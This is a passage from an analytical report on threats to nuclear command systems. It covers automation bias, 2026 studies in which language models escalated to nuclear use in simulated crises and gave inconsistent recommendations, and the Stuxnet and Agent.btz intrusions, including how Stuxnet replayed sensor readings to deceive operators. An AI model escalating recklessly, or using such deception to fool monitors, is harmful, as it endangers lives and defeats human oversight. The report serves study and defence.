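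The West Point paper presents the *Vincennes* as a case of algorithm aversion, in which the crew rejected correct output. The 2024 brief says only that the crew did not seem to recognize the information. Teaching crews to trust the system might help if this crew had distrusted it, but if they misread the screen under stress, they needed a clearer display.

It's also uncertain how much the Navy's attitude to automation contributed. According to the brief, the Navy has several sailors identify a track and warns them that the equipment can fail. But one of the brief's main pieces of evidence is a training manual from 1991, three years after the disaster, which may have been partly a response to it.

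The West Point results offer some hope that training people to be less trusting doesn't have to replace one error with the other, though the two cases might suggest that it does. The cadets followed wrong advice less often than the civilians did without rejecting correct advice more often, although the measure of rejection was poor. The Navy and Army crews, however, shared conditions that no cadet faced, including real danger and recent warnings of attack. A nuclear warning team in a crisis would face both. If ordered to be skeptical of the computer, the team still wouldn't know whether to doubt an alarm or a message that the alarm was false.

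### Why a more reliable machine can produce more bias

A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, quoted by Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with a machine that was constantly very accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. The comparison is partly about consistency, so it doesn't prove that every improvement in accuracy makes people less careful. But it is easy to see why people would stop checking a reliable machine, since checking takes effort and that effort seems wasted if the machine was right the last 500 times.

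After testing Tesla's Autopilot, which steers a car but requires the driver to pay attention, Jon McNeill, then the company's president, wrote in a 2016 email that the system was so comfortable that he had driven past his exits while absorbed in emails and calls. Reliable automation can also leave people out of practice. In 2009, ice interfered with the speed readings of an Air France jet over the Atlantic, and the autopilot switched off. The crew put the aircraft into a stall, which its automated protections normally prevented, and did not recover. A flurry of alerts made it hard for them to see what was happening.

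People who are more biased toward trusting a machine can still have fewer accidents if the machine is accurate enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one machine is wrong in 100 of every 1,000 cases and its wary operators catch 90% of the errors, so 10 get through. A better machine is wrong in only 1 of every 1,000 cases, and its trusting operators catch just 10% of its errors, so about 0.9 get through on average. For tasks such as sorting mail or planning routes, the much lower error rate easily justifies the greater bias.

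Nuclear warning is different because a single error could be catastrophic, and operators are there largely to catch such errors. The second machine makes an error less likely, but if one occurs, the operator has only a 10% chance of stopping it. Evaluators therefore need to measure both how often the system makes mistakes and how often people catch them. The aircraft experiments don't show how often people would catch a warning system's mistakes, because the advice was wrong half the time and participants had only ten rounds to get used to it.

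Research cited by Kahn and colleagues found that the most effective remedies for over-reliance are designs that make users engage critically with the output and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding may increase misplaced trust, particularly among people who know little about AI. The Pentagon requires its planned sensor-fusion software to give the reasoning behind each output, but this may help users less than separate access to the sensors.

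Occasionally inserting a known error and checking whether crews notice it could also keep them alert. This is easy in a training room, but on a live warning display it would mean mixing test data with real data, which is how the false alarm of November 1979 began.

### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

A language model in a decision-support system could also suggest what a leader should do. It's much harder to say whether that kind of advice is wrong than whether an aircraft has been misidentified. Two studies from 2026 give some idea of what models choose in simulated nuclear crises.

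In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intended action and then chose an action, which could differ from the one announced. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 actions that ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. To imitate accidents, the program sometimes replaced a nuclear-level choice with a more extreme one.

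At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games (95%). In the other game, GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns and never went beyond nuclear signaling. A model threatened a strategic nuclear attack in 76% of games. Models reached all-out strategic nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and in the other two cases the accident rule escalated a lesser choice by GPT-5.2. No model chose any of the eight concessions on the list, even when losing.

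King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) describes the main result as models threatening nuclear strikes in 95% of scenarios. This understates the result, because the underlying paper reports actual nuclear use in 95% of games. But the percentage of games makes nuclear use sound more routine than it was. Payne counted 28 choices to use nuclear weapons before the last turn of a game, out of roughly 650 choices in all. Even if both sides had also used nuclear weapons on the last turn of every game, nuclear use would have made up about 11% of choices.

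The rules rewarded escalation. On each turn, the side that chose the more forceful action gained territory in proportion to how much more forceful its action was, and a large enough lead won the game. Threats of strategic attack counted for much less until one side had used a nuclear weapon, so using one made later threats more valuable. Conceding normally lost territory. The absence of concessions may therefore show that the models played the game well, rather than that they would advise a real president never to compromise.

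The instructions pushed the models in the same direction. In one scenario, they were told that failure to strike first meant "certain destruction". In another, they were told that "all options must be considered" because the regime's survival was at stake. The models also played characters, including a premier with a high tolerance for risk and a taste for dramatic gestures. Payne answers that the three models behaved very differently despite identical setups, so the setup can't explain everything. That is fair, but it supports claims about how the models differ better than claims about how dangerous they all are.

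GPT-5.2 changed most between games with and without a deadline. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of games without one and in every game with one. If this carried over to real advice, it would be a serious problem for missile warning, where there is always a deadline. But the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, several of them about national survival, and Payne acknowledges that the design can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario.

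The scenario about a feared first strike comes closest to the problem of false information. The models received intelligence that the enemy was preparing a massive nuclear attack, and were told that their intelligence had significant gaps. In a game against GPT-5.2, Gemini chose all-out nuclear war on the fourth turn. In a game against Gemini, Claude began by returning its forces to their starting positions, and wrote in its reasoning that acting on flawed intelligence could cause the war it was trying to prevent. It later escalated and won. Two models can respond very differently to the same alarming report, but a couple of games are too few to show how consistently either would respond that way.

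### A larger test, with less drama

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gathered much more data in a simpler format. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 about escalation in a crisis and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers varied which country the model was advising and sometimes added sentences that raised the stakes. They ran every version five times on each of eight American and Chinese models, producing about 380,000 answers.

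In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear weapons. The share of answers recommending either nuclear option ranged from 8% for Baidu's ERNIE to 23% for the Chinese model GLM. Nearly all of these answers recommended only a threat. Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2% of its answers, and Claude never did.

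Both studies tested GPT-5.2, and the benchmark used a newer version of Gemini than Payne did. The benchmark had no territory to win and no series of turns over which a crisis could build, which probably explains much of the difference from Payne's results. The two figures also count different things. A model that recommends nuclear use in 1% of answers could still use nuclear weapons at some point in a long game.

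The country being advised affected the models' answers more than the extra sentences did. On average, models chose nuclear options in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and in about 10% when advising the United States. Adding that the nation's survival was in danger, and that a strategic nuclear strike was an option, raised the rate significantly for three models, by at most 8 percentage points. Jensen and colleagues avoid calling the differences between countries bias. Nuclear doctrines do differ, and Pakistan, for example, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional invasion.

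Neither study is good evidence of what a model would tell a leader. In Payne's games, the model played the leader and tried to win. In the benchmark, it gave advice, but only by picking from a list, with no option to ask for more information, consult an ally or send a private message. In a small sample of escalation questions that allowed "none of the above", models chose it 19% of the time, mostly to combine options or attach conditions. A system the Pentagon used would have its own instructions, documents and tools, any of which could change the advice. Newer models have also replaced those in Payne's tournament.

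Neither study gave human experts the same task. Jensen and colleagues cite an earlier war game, led by Max Lamparth, in which language models could be more aggressive than national-security experts, but it had no nuclear options. Without human results for the same task, it's hard to know whether recommending a nuclear threat in 8% or 23% of these scenarios is reckless or roughly what human strategists would do.

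The benchmark's consistency results are easier to interpret because they need no human standard. Models gave the same answer in all five runs for only 43% of escalation prompts, ranging from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. For 24% of prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An official who asked once would see a single recommendation with a tidy rationale and could not know that asking again might produce a different one.

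## Stuxnet: how malware reached an isolated enrichment plant

In the aircraft experiments, participants could check the machine's advice against a picture. In the late 2000s, intruders removed that kind of check at Natanz, an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. Their malicious software, now called Stuxnet, damaged the plant's machines while falsifying readings so that control room screens showed normal operation. The plant's control systems had no connection to the internet.

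The Belarusian antivirus company VirusBlokAda found Stuxnet in June 2010. Stuxnet was a worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer. Neither the United States nor Israel has admitted making it, but journalists and researchers widely attribute it to both. *The technopolitics of cybersecurity* (Aanonsen, 2025) traces the operation to President George W. Bush's search for an alternative to negotiating with Iran or supporting an Israeli air strike.

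### What still had to cross the air gap

Centrifuges at Natanz spin uranium gas at very high speed to separate out the lighter atoms needed for reactor fuel and, at higher concentrations, for bombs. Industrial controllers, small computers with no screen or keyboard, operate the valves and motors. Langner (2013) explains in *To Kill a Centrifuge*, the most detailed public analysis of the attack, that engineers write a controller's program on an ordinary Windows computer, often a laptop, and then connect that computer to the controller. The plant can't run unless somebody brings such a computer, or files for it, across the air gap.

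Natanz needed more maintenance and adjustment than most plants. Its IR-1 centrifuges were obsolete and unreliable. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) cites officials who said that up to 10% failed in a year. Iran coped by adding sensors, valves and software that shut off a failing centrifuge while those around it kept running. It also changed the number and arrangement of the machines over time. Contractors who worked at the plant carried the same laptops between it and their other clients.

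The isolated plant also needed equipment from outside. Iran obtained Siemens controllers in 2002 or 2003 and relied on smuggling networks for other parts. Albright and colleagues mention reports that a foreign intelligence service had already sabotaged some Turkish frequency converters, the devices that set a centrifuge's speed, at Natanz's smaller pilot plant.

### Suppliers, USB drives and a recruited insider

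The best technical evidence suggests that Stuxnet entered the plant through outside companies. Each copy of the 2009 and 2010 versions logged the computers it had passed through. In *W32 Stuxnet Dossier*, Falliere, O Murchu and Chien (2011) of the security company Symantec used the logs from 3,280 copies to trace about 12,000 infections to ten starting points in five organizations, all with a presence in Iran. The attackers had targeted one of these organizations three times in less than a year. Langner argues that Stuxnet entered through contractors because they had legitimate access to the plant but much weaker security.

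The logs show where the worm started, but Falliere and colleagues could not say which laptop or drive carried it into Natanz, and they call their account of how it got in speculation. One copy infected its first computer only 12 hours after the attackers finished it. That leaves little time for a courier to deliver it, although a wrongly set clock could also explain the short gap.

A USB drive fits every account of the intrusion, since a contractor, an employee or a spy could have carried one. Kerr, Rollins and Theohary (2010), in *The Stuxnet Computer Worm*, told Congress that thumb drives had taken the worm to computers without an internet connection. Albright and colleagues suggested that Natanz employees might have unknowingly brought the worm in after using infected personal computers. Neither group had evidence about a particular drive.

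The main dispute is whether the attackers also had someone inside the plant. Zetter and Modderkolk (2019) reported in *How a Secret Dutch Mole Aided the U.S.-Israeli Stuxnet Cyberattack on Iran* that Dutch intelligence had recruited an Iranian engineer, who entered Natanz as a mechanic for a front company and supplied crucial data about the plant. One of their sources called the mole "the most important way of getting the virus into Natanz", according to The Times of Israel's *Dutch mole planted infamous Stuxnet virus in Iran's nuclear program*.

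In January 2024 the Dutch newspaper *de Volkskrant* reported that the engineer was Dutch, not Iranian as earlier reporting had said, according to Iran International's *New Revelations Shed More Light On Sabotage Of Iran Nuclear Program*. The newspaper named him as Erik van Sabben, who worked for a transport company in Dubai, did business in Iran and had an Iranian wife. Its two-year investigation drew on dozens of interviews, 19 of them with people from Dutch intelligence, according to Dutch News' *Dutch engineer carried out Iranian nuclear sabotage* (2024).

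That is substantial support for a Dutch role, but the details are less well supported. One source said the malware was in a water pump that van Sabben installed. Langner, quoted in SecurityWeek's *Dutch Engineer Used Water Pump to Get Billion-Dollar Stuxnet Malware*, responded that "a water pump cannot carry a copy of Stuxnet". Michael Hayden, who ran the CIA at the time, said he couldn't confirm the pump story because the matter was still classified. NL Times reported that it is unclear whether van Sabben knew what he was carrying.

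An insider and infected contractors may both have played a part, at different times. Cyber Daily reports that van Sabben apparently brought in an early version and that there were probably several phases of infection. Langner had inferred something similar from the code in 2013. A 2007 version could reach a computer only if somebody installed it directly or opened an infected file, whereas the 2009 version spread by itself, so Langner suspected that the attackers had lost their access to authorized staff. Van Sabben's death in a motorcycle crash about two years after the 2007 operation fits this inference, but nobody has shown that the attackers had relied on him for that access.

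### Normal readings from failing machines

Stuxnet also hid its attack from the plant's operators, who could otherwise have stopped it. The 2007 version closed valves so that gas built up inside the centrifuges and strained their rotors. Before doing so, it recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings, which it then replayed in a loop throughout the attack. The operators saw normal pressures on their screens, and any alarm software that used the same data received the same false readings. The plant's own control program kept running, but it was responding to the replayed readings and its commands no longer had any effect.

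The 2009 version ran the rotors much too fast for a few minutes and then, about a month later, slowed them almost to a stop before bringing them back up. Langner found that it suspended the controller's normal program, whereas many accounts say that it too replayed recordings. With the program suspended, the controller's memory kept the speeds from just before the attack, so a screen that displayed them would have gone on showing the old numbers. A healthy centrifuge runs at constant speed, so an unchanging number would have looked right. Langner could not establish whether the control room displayed rotor speeds at all.

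Aanonsen, following the journalist David Sanger, writes that the managers at Natanz became convinced that human error had caused the damage. Sanger's sources were Americans who had taken part in the operation, so they probably knew the managers' reactions only through intelligence. In the same account, operators watched data recorded weeks earlier, which doesn't match the 21-second loop. Langner, who examined the code, is the better source on that point.

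In 1979 American officers could check a false display against the sensors, but at Natanz in 2007 Stuxnet falsified the data in the controller, which supplied every screen and alarm. The staff needed evidence that bypassed the controller. In the later attack, sound could have provided it. Langner thinks experienced staff in the hall could have heard 164 or more centrifuges slowing down and speeding up again if they had taken off their ear protection.

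The operators could also see the broken machines, but they knew that IR-1 centrifuges broke often, so the breakages looked like ordinary failures. Langner argues that the attackers could have destroyed hundreds of centrifuges at once but chose to wear them out gradually so that the failures would pass for poor engineering. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013) adds that the 2007 attack affected only six of the 18 groups of centrifuges in a section of the plant, which could have kept losses too low to make an operator suspicious.

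Other features hid the worm from people outside the plant. It did damage only where it found a particular configuration of equipment, so most owners of infected computers had no reason to investigate. The 2010 versions also carried digital signatures, which Windows uses to check that a program comes from a known company. The attackers had stolen the signing keys from two hardware manufacturers, Realtek and JMicron. Somebody submitted a copy of the 2007 version to a public scanning service that year, but antivirus software did not recognize it, and researchers took about six years to identify it.

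In April 2026 the security company SentinelOne described Fast16, an even older tool for falsifying information. SecurityWeek's *Pre-Stuxnet Sabotage Malware ‘Fast16’ Linked to US-Iran Cyber Tensions* reports that it tampered with software for high-precision calculations in a 2005 attack. Schneier on Security's *Fast16 Malware* (2026) says it was almost certainly the work of a state, probably the United States, and that the target was Iran. Fast16 spread across networks, so an engineer who repeated a calculation on a colleague's computer might have got the same wrong answer.

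Malware of this kind could mislead a nuclear force without altering a warning display. It might corrupt the calculations engineers use to set an alarm threshold or predict a missile's path, and officers on duty years later would have no reason to suspect anything.

### How much damage it did

The usual estimate of about 1,000 lost centrifuges comes from Albright and colleagues, who used international inspectors' reports. Natanz had 8,692 centrifuges installed in November 2009. By February 2010, Iran had disconnected 11 of the 18 groups in one section, and it replaced about 1,000 machines around that time. The worm's code also listed the motors' normal frequency as 1,064 hertz, the same figure a government official had given Albright's institute for the IR-1 centrifuge in 2008.

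But Albright and colleagues could not confirm that the plant used the makes of frequency converter the worm looked for, and they acknowledged that faulty parts might have caused the failures. *Secret Dutch mole aided Stuxnet attack on Iran's nuke program*, Bob's article in the *Jerusalem Post*, gives a figure of about 2,000 centrifuges. Iran's president at the time, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, admitted to problems with only "a limited number". *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (Barzashka, 2013) calls the evidence of the worm's impact circumstantial and inconclusive. The figure of 1,000 is best read as the number of centrifuges that failed around the time of the attack. Stuxnet may have broken most, some or conceivably none of them.

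Estimates of the delay to Iran's program differ even more. Langner puts it at two years. Rebecca Slayton, a Cornell University researcher, puts it at under three months in the Belfer Center's *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*. Barzashka finds no setback. She thinks the worm may have benefited Iran, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran’s nuclear program?*, because it made the Iranians more careful about security while the rest of the world relaxed, believing the program was in trouble.

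This disagreement is partly about what to measure. Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013, according to the Cato Institute, and production rose even during the months when many centrifuges failed. But output stayed well below what the centrifuges should have achieved. In early 2011 the Institute for Science and International Security concluded that Stuxnet had slowed the plant's expansion without delaying the build-up of uranium, as Daily Alert's *Iran's Natanz Nuclear Facility Recovered Quickly from Stuxnet Cyberattack* (2011) reports.

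The institute also thought Iran might have materials for only 12,000 to 15,000 IR-1 centrifuges in total, according to the Iran Times. Iran had already installed 9,000 and lost another 1,000 to ordinary breakdowns, so losing 1,000 more would have used up between a fifth and a half of the remaining materials.

### A worm that its makers could not recall

By the end of September 2010, Stuxnet had infected about 100,000 computers in more than 155 countries, about 60% of them in Iran. According to a popular story, a programming error let it escape from Natanz when an engineer connected a laptop to an infected controller. Langner rejects this because an infected controller contained the code that did the damage but not the code that spread the worm. In his account, contractors carried the worm to other clients, whose networks had links to offices elsewhere.

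The attackers could not switch off the code already inside the controllers. In August 2010 Iran also cut the connection between infected computers and the servers the attackers had used to monitor and update the worm. In a nuclear crisis, a government that had planted such a program in an adversary's command network might want to withdraw it as a concession and be unable to. A worm meant for a conventional headquarters could also reach nuclear systems by accident if the same contractors served both.

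### How far the comparison with NC3 goes

An attacker would have different aims in a command system than in an enrichment plant. At Natanz, the attackers wanted to wear out machines over months without anyone noticing. Someone attacking a warning system might need officers to believe something false for only ten minutes. That attacker would need less disguise, which Langner thinks accounted for well over half of Stuxnet's development cost. The intruder would still have to stay hidden until the chosen moment.

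The closest equivalent to the Natanz deception would be replaying quiet warning screens to hide a real attack. An empty sky, like a rotor turning at constant speed, is fairly easy to imitate. Inventing an attack is harder because the false missiles would have to appear consistently across satellites, radars and several command posts. Inconsistencies exposed the random numbers of June 1980 as false within minutes. A government that merely suspected tampering might stop trusting quiet screens and might treat an ordinary sensor fault as the start of an attack.

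Stuxnet also took years and the resources of at least one state. Hayden reportedly told one of *de Volkskrant*'s sources that it had cost $1 billion to $2 billion, a figure that security researchers Costin Raiu and Mikko Hypponen doubt. Falliere and colleagues estimate that the version they studied needed five to ten core developers for about six months, plus managers and testers. Even at a generous $500,000 per person per year, ten developers would have cost $2.5 million for those six months, which is less than 3% of the total even if Stuxnet cost a tenth of Hayden's lower figure.

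In the Belfer Center brief, Slayton attributes most of the cost to intelligence. Engineers often pass on what they know about running a plant without writing it down, so the attackers needed human spies as well as hackers. Langner adds that the attackers must have tested the worm on working centrifuges filled with real uranium gas. The resulting weapon was fragile because changing the centrifuge layout would have made the 2007 attack useless. Iran did change the layout over the years.

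The age and variety of American NC3 could offer similar protection, since an attack designed for one of its 250 or so systems might fail on the next. Langner worries more about power stations and chemical plants, where many sites use nearly identical equipment. But Natanz's apparently homemade monitoring software did not protect it, because the controllers beneath were standard Siemens products. The designers of old equipment may also not have expected this kind of intruder. As the Pentagon moves nuclear communications toward internet-like networks, more of the system will depend on parts that attackers can buy and study.

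### Which costs AI could lower

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) notes that scholars seem to lean toward the view that attackers already have the advantage in cyberspace, though there is no consensus. It does not try to settle whether AI will favor attackers or defenders. Breaking down the cost of Stuxnet shows more clearly where AI would help.

| What the attackers needed | How much AI is likely to help |
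|---|---|
| Unknown flaws in common software | A great deal, since AI models can already find them |
| Working code | A great deal |
| Knowledge of the plant's design | Considerably, where documents, photographs or stolen files exist |
| Engineers' unwritten knowledge | Little |
| A way across the air gap | Little with the physical step; more with choosing and deceiving a contractor |
| A realistic test site | Some, through simulation |

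Langner, an outsider, worked out details of the plant's layout, valves and sensors from public material. He examined Iranian television footage frame by frame, including shots of the control-room screens. AI can now search thousands of hours of video for such details, which would exhaust a team of analysts. But it can't supply what only a mechanic knows, such as which gauge always reads slightly high, unless somebody has recorded it.

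AI could also fix mistakes that make some malware harmless. DomainTools' *ZionSiphon OT Malware First Attempts?* (2026) describes a program intended for industrial control systems that cannot activate in its target environment because the code that checks its location contains an error. A competent coding assistant might have caught that error, but fixing it would not have given the program's makers the knowledge of a particular plant that Stuxnet's makers had.

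If Slayton is right that intelligence was the largest expense, another Stuxnet would cost almost as much even if the code were free. The states most likely to attack a rival's nuclear command can afford the code anyway. AI may help them more by saving time. The 2007 attack depended on the target's layout staying the same, and a change would be less of a problem for a team that could rewrite and retest its code in days. Smaller states and criminal groups would gain more from cheaper code, but they would probably begin with easier targets than NC3.

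Defenders can use the same tools, and Slayton points out that they have full access to their own systems, while an attacker must find a way in. An air gap reduces that advantage because staff have to carry each repair across it by hand, and every delivery gives an intruder another chance to get in. Defenders also can't patch everything, because some attacks don't depend on programming errors. Langner found that Stuxnet took control of the Siemens equipment through its normal features, and manufacturers are slow to remove features that customers use.

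AI monitoring would probably have caught the crude part of the 2007 deception, a loop of pressure readings that repeated every 21 seconds. Real readings fluctuate and don't repeat exactly, so even simple software could have detected the loop if someone had thought to check for one. An attacker today could use AI to generate fake readings that never repeat. Detecting those would require a gauge that the controller could not alter and a person assigned to check it.

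## Agent.btz: how malware entered classified US military networks

In October 2008, while Stuxnet was still secret, the United States discovered a worm, Agent.btz, in its own military networks that carry secret and top-secret information. The worm was far cruder than Stuxnet, and nobody has reported any physical damage from it. Three years later, Pentagon officials still considered the infection the most serious breach of their classified computers.

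### The official account and later reporting

The press reported the infection in November 2008, according to NDTV, but William Lynn, then the deputy defense secretary, gave the first official confirmation in August 2010. In *Defending a New Domain* (Lynn, 2010), he wrote that a foreign intelligence agency had put malicious code on a flash drive, which someone then inserted into a military laptop at a base in the Middle East. The code loaded itself onto one of Central Command's networks and spread undetected through classified and unclassified systems.

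In a talk that appears in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Foreign Affairs LIVE*, Lynn said someone was using the drive to move data from unclassified networks to classified ones. Until then, he said, "we did not think our classified networks could be penetrated". If people were regularly carrying files into those networks, that confidence never had much basis.

The Washington Post's longer account, *Cyber-intruder sparks massive federal response* (Nakashima, 2011), draws on interviews with two dozen current and former officials and others who knew about the operation. Agent.btz had circulated on the internet for months and turned up on a NATO government's military computers in June 2008. In October, analysts at the National Security Agency (NSA) found it on SIPRNet, a network for secret material. It had also infected JWICS, which carries top-secret information to officials around the world.

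In this account, one likely scenario is that a soldier, official or contractor in Afghanistan used a thumb drive at an internet cafe and then plugged it into a classified computer. Investigators collected thousands of drives but never identified the one that started the infection, so it is unclear how Lynn could be sure that it began with a laptop in the Middle East. He may have meant the earliest case that investigators could trace.

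It is also unclear whether anyone aimed the worm at the Pentagon. *Insiders Doubt 2008 Pentagon Hack Was Foreign Spy Attack* (Shachtman, 2010) reports that members of the military who worked on the clean-up were reluctant to blame a foreign government. Agent.btz was a variant of an older worm that the security company Symantec had rated a very low risk. Lynn insisted to Shachtman that it was "tied to a foreign intelligence service" but would not discuss the evidence. Russia, the main suspect, called the allegation groundless. Some of Nakashima's sources were certain that the Defense Department was the target, while others thought the worm might have come from Russian criminals.

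In 2011 Dawn quoted an official who said the worm had never been limited to government computers. That is consistent with an accidental infection, although a spy agency might also release a worm widely and wait to see where it spread. An accident would be more worrying, because it would mean a common worm had reached a top-secret network without anyone trying to put it there.

### How analysts found the worm and removed it

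Agent.btz could not steal anything until an outside computer told it which files to take and how to send them. Infected machines therefore kept sending coded requests for instructions. An analyst noticed these requests while working on an NSA team that looks for suspicious activity on secure networks. The team could not tell how long the worm had been there.

Senior officials learned of the breach on October 24. By the next afternoon, the team had a program that recognized the worm's requests and answered them with an order to shut down. The team was afraid of disrupting software that commanders used in battle, so they first loaded a server onto a truck, drove it to another defense agency's office and tested the program there. The program permanently silenced the worm on the test server.

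Cleaning every infected computer took much longer. Staff had to take machines offline, clean them and reformat their hard drives. Nakashima reports that new infections subsided in early 2009, while Shachtman writes that the whole effort, Operation Buckshot Yankee, took nearly 14 months. STRATCOM also helped lead the defense of military networks at the time. Its commander, General Kevin Chilton, recalled asking how many computers were on the network and how they were set up, and still having no answer more than a month later.

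Officials told Nakashima that no evidence had emerged that Agent.btz had reached its controllers or delivered secret documents to an enemy. Lynn wrote only that data "could be transferred" abroad, which is consistent with their account. But one officer told Shachtman it was unclear how much information the worm had collected and whether any of it got out.

Agent.btz was probably discovered in large part because the networks were isolated. SIPRNet and JWICS had so little connection to the internet that the worm's requests to an outside computer had almost no way out, and such requests are easier to notice on a network that should not produce any. But a program that carried all its instructions with it, like the code that damaged the centrifuges at Natanz, would not have needed to send requests. The discovery of Agent.btz is therefore weak evidence that the NSA would have noticed a program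 designed to falsify a warning display.

Agent.btz is not publicly known to have affected any nuclear system. Nakashima names none among the infected systems, and the battle plans she mentions were for Iraq and Afghanistan. The Pentagon would have good reason to keep an infected nuclear system secret, so its silence does not prove that there was none. Malware might also affect a nuclear decision without reaching a nuclear system, by altering intelligence files on JWICS, but nobody has reported that Agent.btz altered any.

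### The ban on drives and the new Cyber Command

In November 2008 the Pentagon banned thumb drives across the department worldwide. Officers in the field objected because many used the drives to download combat imagery or share reports after operations. The full ban lasted until February 2010, when the Pentagon had other protections in place and allowed some use again.

The officers had a point, as the disconnected databases behind the Minab strike show. If a military bans drives without providing a convenient, approved way to transfer data, some people will probably break the rule.

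The breach also helped bring about US Cyber Command, which defends military networks and conducts offensive operations. US Cyber Command's *Our History* describes two earlier task forces under STRATCOM, one to defend networks and one to plan attacks. Defense Secretary Robert Gates ordered their reorganization in June 2009, and the new command began work in May 2010. General Keith Alexander, who led both the NSA and the new command, called Buckshot Yankee "a great catalyst". But *US Cyber Command's First Decade* traces the idea to years earlier, and Shachtman reports that Pentagon leaders were already considering such a merger before November 2008.

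### What "separate" means on a military network

Nakashima describes networks such as SIPRNet and JWICS as typically air-gapped, while Shachtman writes that they have "only the thinnest of connections" to the public internet. A network with even a thin connection is not strictly air-gapped. People loosely call networks "separate" under several arrangements that protect against different things.

| Arrangement | How it works | What it stops | What it leaves open |
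|---|---|---|---|
| No outside link (a true air gap) | People carry all data in and out by hand | Attackers who can only work over a network | Infected drives and equipment, careless staff and insiders |
| Controlled transfer point | A gateway inspects files before passing them on, or hardware lets data flow in one direction only | Most unwanted traffic, and any reply over a one-way link | False or harmful content that passes inspection |
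| Encryption on shared cables or satellites | Devices at each end scramble the data and check that nobody has changed it | Outsiders who try to read or alter messages on the way | Infected computers at either end, jamming, cut cables and flaws in the encryption |

Early-warning centers need live sensor data, so their systems have to rely on some combination of transfer points and encryption rather than a true air gap. A true air gap suits computers that can receive data later, such as those that engineers use to test software.

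One-way hardware gives strong protection, but what it protects against depends on which way data can flow. If data can only enter a network, an intruder will find it hard to steal secrets but can still send in something false. A power plant that reports its status to head office can use a link that only sends data out, so that outsiders can't send commands or false readings through it. A warning center must both receive and send data, so it can't get both kinds of protection from a single one-way link. Inspection at the gateway helps with known malware, but a false report in the correct format is much harder to catch because nothing is wrong with the file itself.

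Encryption lets a military run a secret network over cables or satellites that also carry other people's traffic. This is cheaper than laying separate cables, and nuclear communications already run partly over commercial infrastructure. But the encryption devices encrypt whatever the computers send, including malware, so an encrypted link between two bases would have delivered Agent.btz intact.

### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

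Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on December 5 that each company, during tests of models it had not yet released, had discovered mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption methods that internet security relies on. Because the flaws lie in the mathematics itself, they were there long before either company noticed them, and another country could have found them too. The companies had already reported them to the US government.

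Three days earlier, the NSA (2026) had advised the operators of "national security systems" to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to resist quantum computers. These systems include those for military command and control, according to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*. The two companies say the weaknesses do not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics.

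The public statements omit most of what an outsider would need to judge the danger to NC3. Anthropic and OpenAI did not name the algorithms, and they are withholding their methods and the exact timing of the discoveries. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed that the discovery is new and valid and concerns algorithms in use. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that the centre's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, declined to identify them or to say whether the threat involved quantum computers. None of the statements indicates how much time or computing power an attack would need, or whether any nuclear system uses the affected algorithms.

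The NSA's instructions may hint at what the companies found. They tell operators to list their public-key algorithms, which let two computers set up a protected link without first sharing a secret, and their digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or made a program. If the weaknesses affect signatures, an attacker might be able to forge a software update that even an isolated computer would accept. But the instructions would also make sense purely as a precaution against quantum computers, so they don't establish what the weaknesses are.

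In nuclear command, forged messages could be more dangerous than stolen ones, because a convincing false message sent during a crisis might influence a decision at once. An enemy learns fairly little from decrypting yesterday's warning message. War plans are an exception because they can remain accurate for years, and the NSA warns that adversaries are already storing encrypted data to read later.

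The *Joint Statement from ONCD, NSA, and CISA on Recent Advances* (2026) said that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". Whitehouse also saw no immediate threat. He did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery, which he thought would remain "the domain of national security". This is less reassuring for nuclear commanders than for bank customers, because the commanders' most likely adversaries are states.

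Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems to the newer standards in the first half of 2027. Operators of national security systems face a January 1 deadline under the NSA's own version of those standards (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). Military hardware will probably take longer to change, since the NSA warns that the signature checks in some devices may be impossible to update after purchase. Lynn wrote in 2010 that the Pentagon took an average of 81 months to get a new computer system working after first funding it. At that pace, a replacement funded this month would be ready in September 2033. Replacing an encryption device should be faster than building a whole system, but it would be difficult on a satellite in orbit.

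The newer standards may eventually need replacing too. On November 30 Anthropic published a theoretical quantum attack on the mathematics behind two of them. Experts told MeriTalk that it falls far short of breaking either standard, and Whitehouse and the companies say it is unrelated to the secret discoveries. Still, it supports the NSA's advice to buy equipment whose algorithms can be replaced again.

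AFP's *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) repeats a New York Times report that the NSA had asked the two companies to suspend their cryptography research. The companies argue that slowing legitimate research would not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. They are probably right, but a spy could steal any such discovery before the military has replaced its equipment.

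### Other malware for isolated networks

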